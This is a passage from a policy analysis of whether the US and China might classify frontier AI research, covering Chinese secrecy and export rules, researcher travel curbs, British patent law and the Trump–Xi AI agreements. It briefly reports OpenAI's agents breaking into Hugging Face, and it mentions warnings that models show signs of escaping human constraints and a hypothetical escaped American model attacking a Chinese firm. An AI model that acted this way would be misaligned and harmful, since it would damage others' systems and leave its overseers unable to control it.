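The table also assumes that each government knows what the other has chosen. In practice, governments have to guess, and they often assume the worst. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalised its AI companies. A government that mistakes ordinary supervision for a secret weapons programme will set *p* too low, and may classify its own research in response to a programme that doesn't exist.

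### What Chinese law allows

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets defines a state secret as a matter that relates to national security and interests, that officials have designated through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a certain time. This definition is from China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), an English text of an earlier version. The revision that took effect in May 2024 kept the definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The subjects the law lists include science and technology.

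China's definition of a state secret does not require the government to own or control the information, a requirement that keeps commercial research out of the American system. The 2010 text also requires every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets, while the penalties in the American order apply only to people with some tie to the government. On this wording, Chinese officials could declare a private laboratory's training method a state secret without a contract or a new law. They would still have to make that decision, whereas nuclear data in the United States is secret as soon as it exists.

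A Chinese company would also have little hope of blocking classification in court. Chinese judges don't strike down secrecy rules for violating freedom of speech. The current *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (LexisNexis, 2024) puts all secrecy work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* (2024) says that the 2024 changes to China's state secrets law mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. Beijing has many gentler ways than classification to influence an AI company, including model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a state takeover could drive away the engineers and weaken the competition that made Chinese models good. Broad secrecy would carry much the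 same risk.

### Limits on researchers' travel

Beijing has focused more visibly on the people who know the secrets. In 2025 officials in several technology centres warned AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that travellers might reveal too much or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The warning was advice rather than a formal ban.

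Insiders told The Decoder that DeepSeek's model developers had to hand in their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the state had made the rule. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes similar demands at other companies. By May 2026, people doing "advanced AI work" needed official approval to go abroad, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The rule reportedly covered start-up founders and executives as well as researchers. China had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state companies, but rarely by people at private firms.

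These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources. If they are right, China has adopted only one part of a clearance system, by limiting where researchers can take their knowledge. The researchers' employers still publish the weights of the models they build.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones used in models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. They are part of a wider package of 40 technologies. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of the 40 and would need a licence to export the other 26.

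ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model would be covered if it met any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 calculations used in training, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place in the world's top ten on some public measure. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. The third is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any successful model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering only models trained on "important data", data whose leak could endanger security or the economy.

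The commerce ministry's published answers to reporters set out how the draft would treat different activities.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exporting AI technology that writes and alters malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting AI technology that helps find software flaws | Licence |
| Installing a covered model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence |
| Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
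| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sharing technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| Selling access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |

China's draft would control model weights and the methods behind them but let companies keep selling the models' answers. This is nearly the reverse of the American order against Anthropic in June, which treated use over the internet as an export. The draft shows that a government can restrict a method without closing the business that depends on it.

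One part of the package took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. The registration form includes a field for the technology's secrecy grade, so officials at least allow that an exporter may hold something classified.

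The duty to register has not stopped open releases. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But companies still need a licence, even though it is granted automatically. If Beijing wanted to keep a particular model at home, it could stop granting the licence automatically, without using the state secrets law.

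### What China gains from openness, and what worries it

Releasing model weights has given China advantages that it would lose through secrecy. ChinaTalk calls openness the country's "secret sauce" because it won foreign users' trust and made Chinese companies serious competitors to American ones, though it cost them revenue. Zhou Li, in a September 2026 essay on AI and global governance, writes that leading Chinese models cost a fraction of what comparable closed American models do, sometimes less than a tenth. Anyone can run them without paying a licence fee, which puts pressure on American companies that depend on selling access.

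Officials have nevertheless become more worried about what the models can do. In July, the research firm Trivium China was already discussing reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, called loss of control over AI a real risk. The commentary blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and recommended more guardrails and more open-source cooperation.

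In November, *Qiushi* published a longer essay under the name Qing Yuan that went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. It also said that no single country could manage such risks alone, and accused unnamed countries of treating AI too much as a security matter and imposing one-sided export controls. Beijing had proposed its own controls a month earlier.

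The party journal essay called for international cooperation rather than secrecy, and it does not set policy. But the concerns it raises are hard to reconcile with releasing open weights, which cannot be recalled. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry justified the October draft partly by the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire AI that writes malicious code. If Chinese officials came to believe that a Chinese model could seriously help such actors, they would have a reason to stop its release unrelated to competition with the United States. Officials in Washington might be unable to distinguish that decision from the start of a military project.

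### Britain and other countries that depend on American models

To keep research secret, the United States would also need help from allies whose citizens do some of the same work. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London. Britain's Patents Act 1977 contains a power much like the one in the American Invention Secrecy Act. The head of the patent office can forbid publication of an application if it contains information that might harm national security. The office grants no patent while the ban lasts, and anyone who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. People living in Britain also need permission before they first apply abroad for a patent on military technology or on anything else whose publication might harm national security.

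Like the American law, this power doesn't cover companies that never apply for a patent. The National Security Act 2023 punishes passing trade secrets to a foreign power with up to 14 years in prison, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own discoveries. If the United States classified a training method and a London laboratory found it independently, British ministers would probably have to pass a new law or ask the laboratory to keep the method secret.

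Allies such as Britain would have less reason to help Washington if American secrecy also cut them off from American AI. How much they lost would depend on what Washington classified. If it classified only methods, foreign hospitals and banks could keep using American models. If it classified weights, American companies would have to remove them from ordinary data centres abroad, though they might still serve foreign customers from secure buildings at home. If it reserved a model for cleared users, a few allied agencies might get access through intelligence agreements, but almost no foreign businesses would.

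The export order in June gave these countries a preview. RUSI notes that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. It also notes that the European Commission has proposed its own package of AI tools and infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can train models at the leaders' pace, but think governments can realistically control where models run and what happens to their data. They also think governments should negotiate guarantees of access, share resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

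If classification took commercial models off the market, many of the open models customers could turn to would be Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. Classification could therefore send customers to China, the country it was meant to hold back. That risk should deter officials who care about market share, but it matters less to those who think a model is too dangerous for anyone to sell.

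### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he expected competition between the two countries to continue unchanged. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

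Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had not yet said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Trump was reluctant to share much because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

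None of this does much to reduce the pressure for secrecy. A promise about who gives orders in war doesn't limit research, and neither country can check it without looking inside the other's military systems. The incident channel could help more. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the accident as a deliberate American attack. A government that gets such explanations has less reason to assume the worst about its rival's laboratories.

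The talks could also create secrets. Information that Beijing supplied in confidence would become secret, because the American order lets officials classify what foreign governments give them. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the United States has classified its main test of hacking ability, so its officials would have to withhold it or declassify some of it for China before doing so for American researchers.

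A stronger agreement, such as a shared limit on training, would reassure both sides more, but it would need inspectors, who would learn things about data centres and training runs that both governments wanted to keep from everyone else. Each country might also have to keep secret any methods that made it easier to cheat with fewer chips. The centrifuge agreement shows that governments can agree to keep such methods secret without sharing their designs, since each of the four governments could classify its own work. Hacking is the most likely subject for a similar agreement between the United States and China, because both governments already accept that some knowledge of it should not spread.

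### The Chinese decision that would matter most

A Chinese breakthrough would alarm Washington, but if the United States had fallen behind, it would have less to hide. Classification would become much more attractive to Washington if Beijing ordered Chinese companies to stop releasing their best weights while the research continued. One objection to classification at present is that a Chinese company may soon give away something similar to whatever Washington classified. Beijing's order would remove that objection, at least until the secret leaked or someone else made the same discovery. In the two-state table, the order would also move the United States from the column where its best reply is to stay open to the column where its best reply is to classify.

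American officials would need to interpret Chinese companies' behaviour carefully, because a company might stop giving away weights simply to earn more revenue. Refused export licences would be better evidence of a government decision, especially if well-known researchers also stopped publishing, as American physicists did before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. A move into military work would also be better evidence, and it would stand out because the Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's arms industry.

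Washington could prompt Beijing to take firmer control by classifying frontier research first. According to The Cairo Review, one condition that would lead Beijing to do so is evidence that American laboratories have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities. A sudden American decision to classify the research would look like that evidence, whatever the real reason for it.

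The case for classification could weaken if a Chinese company published the weights of a model that matched the best American ones at hacking, because there would be little left to protect.
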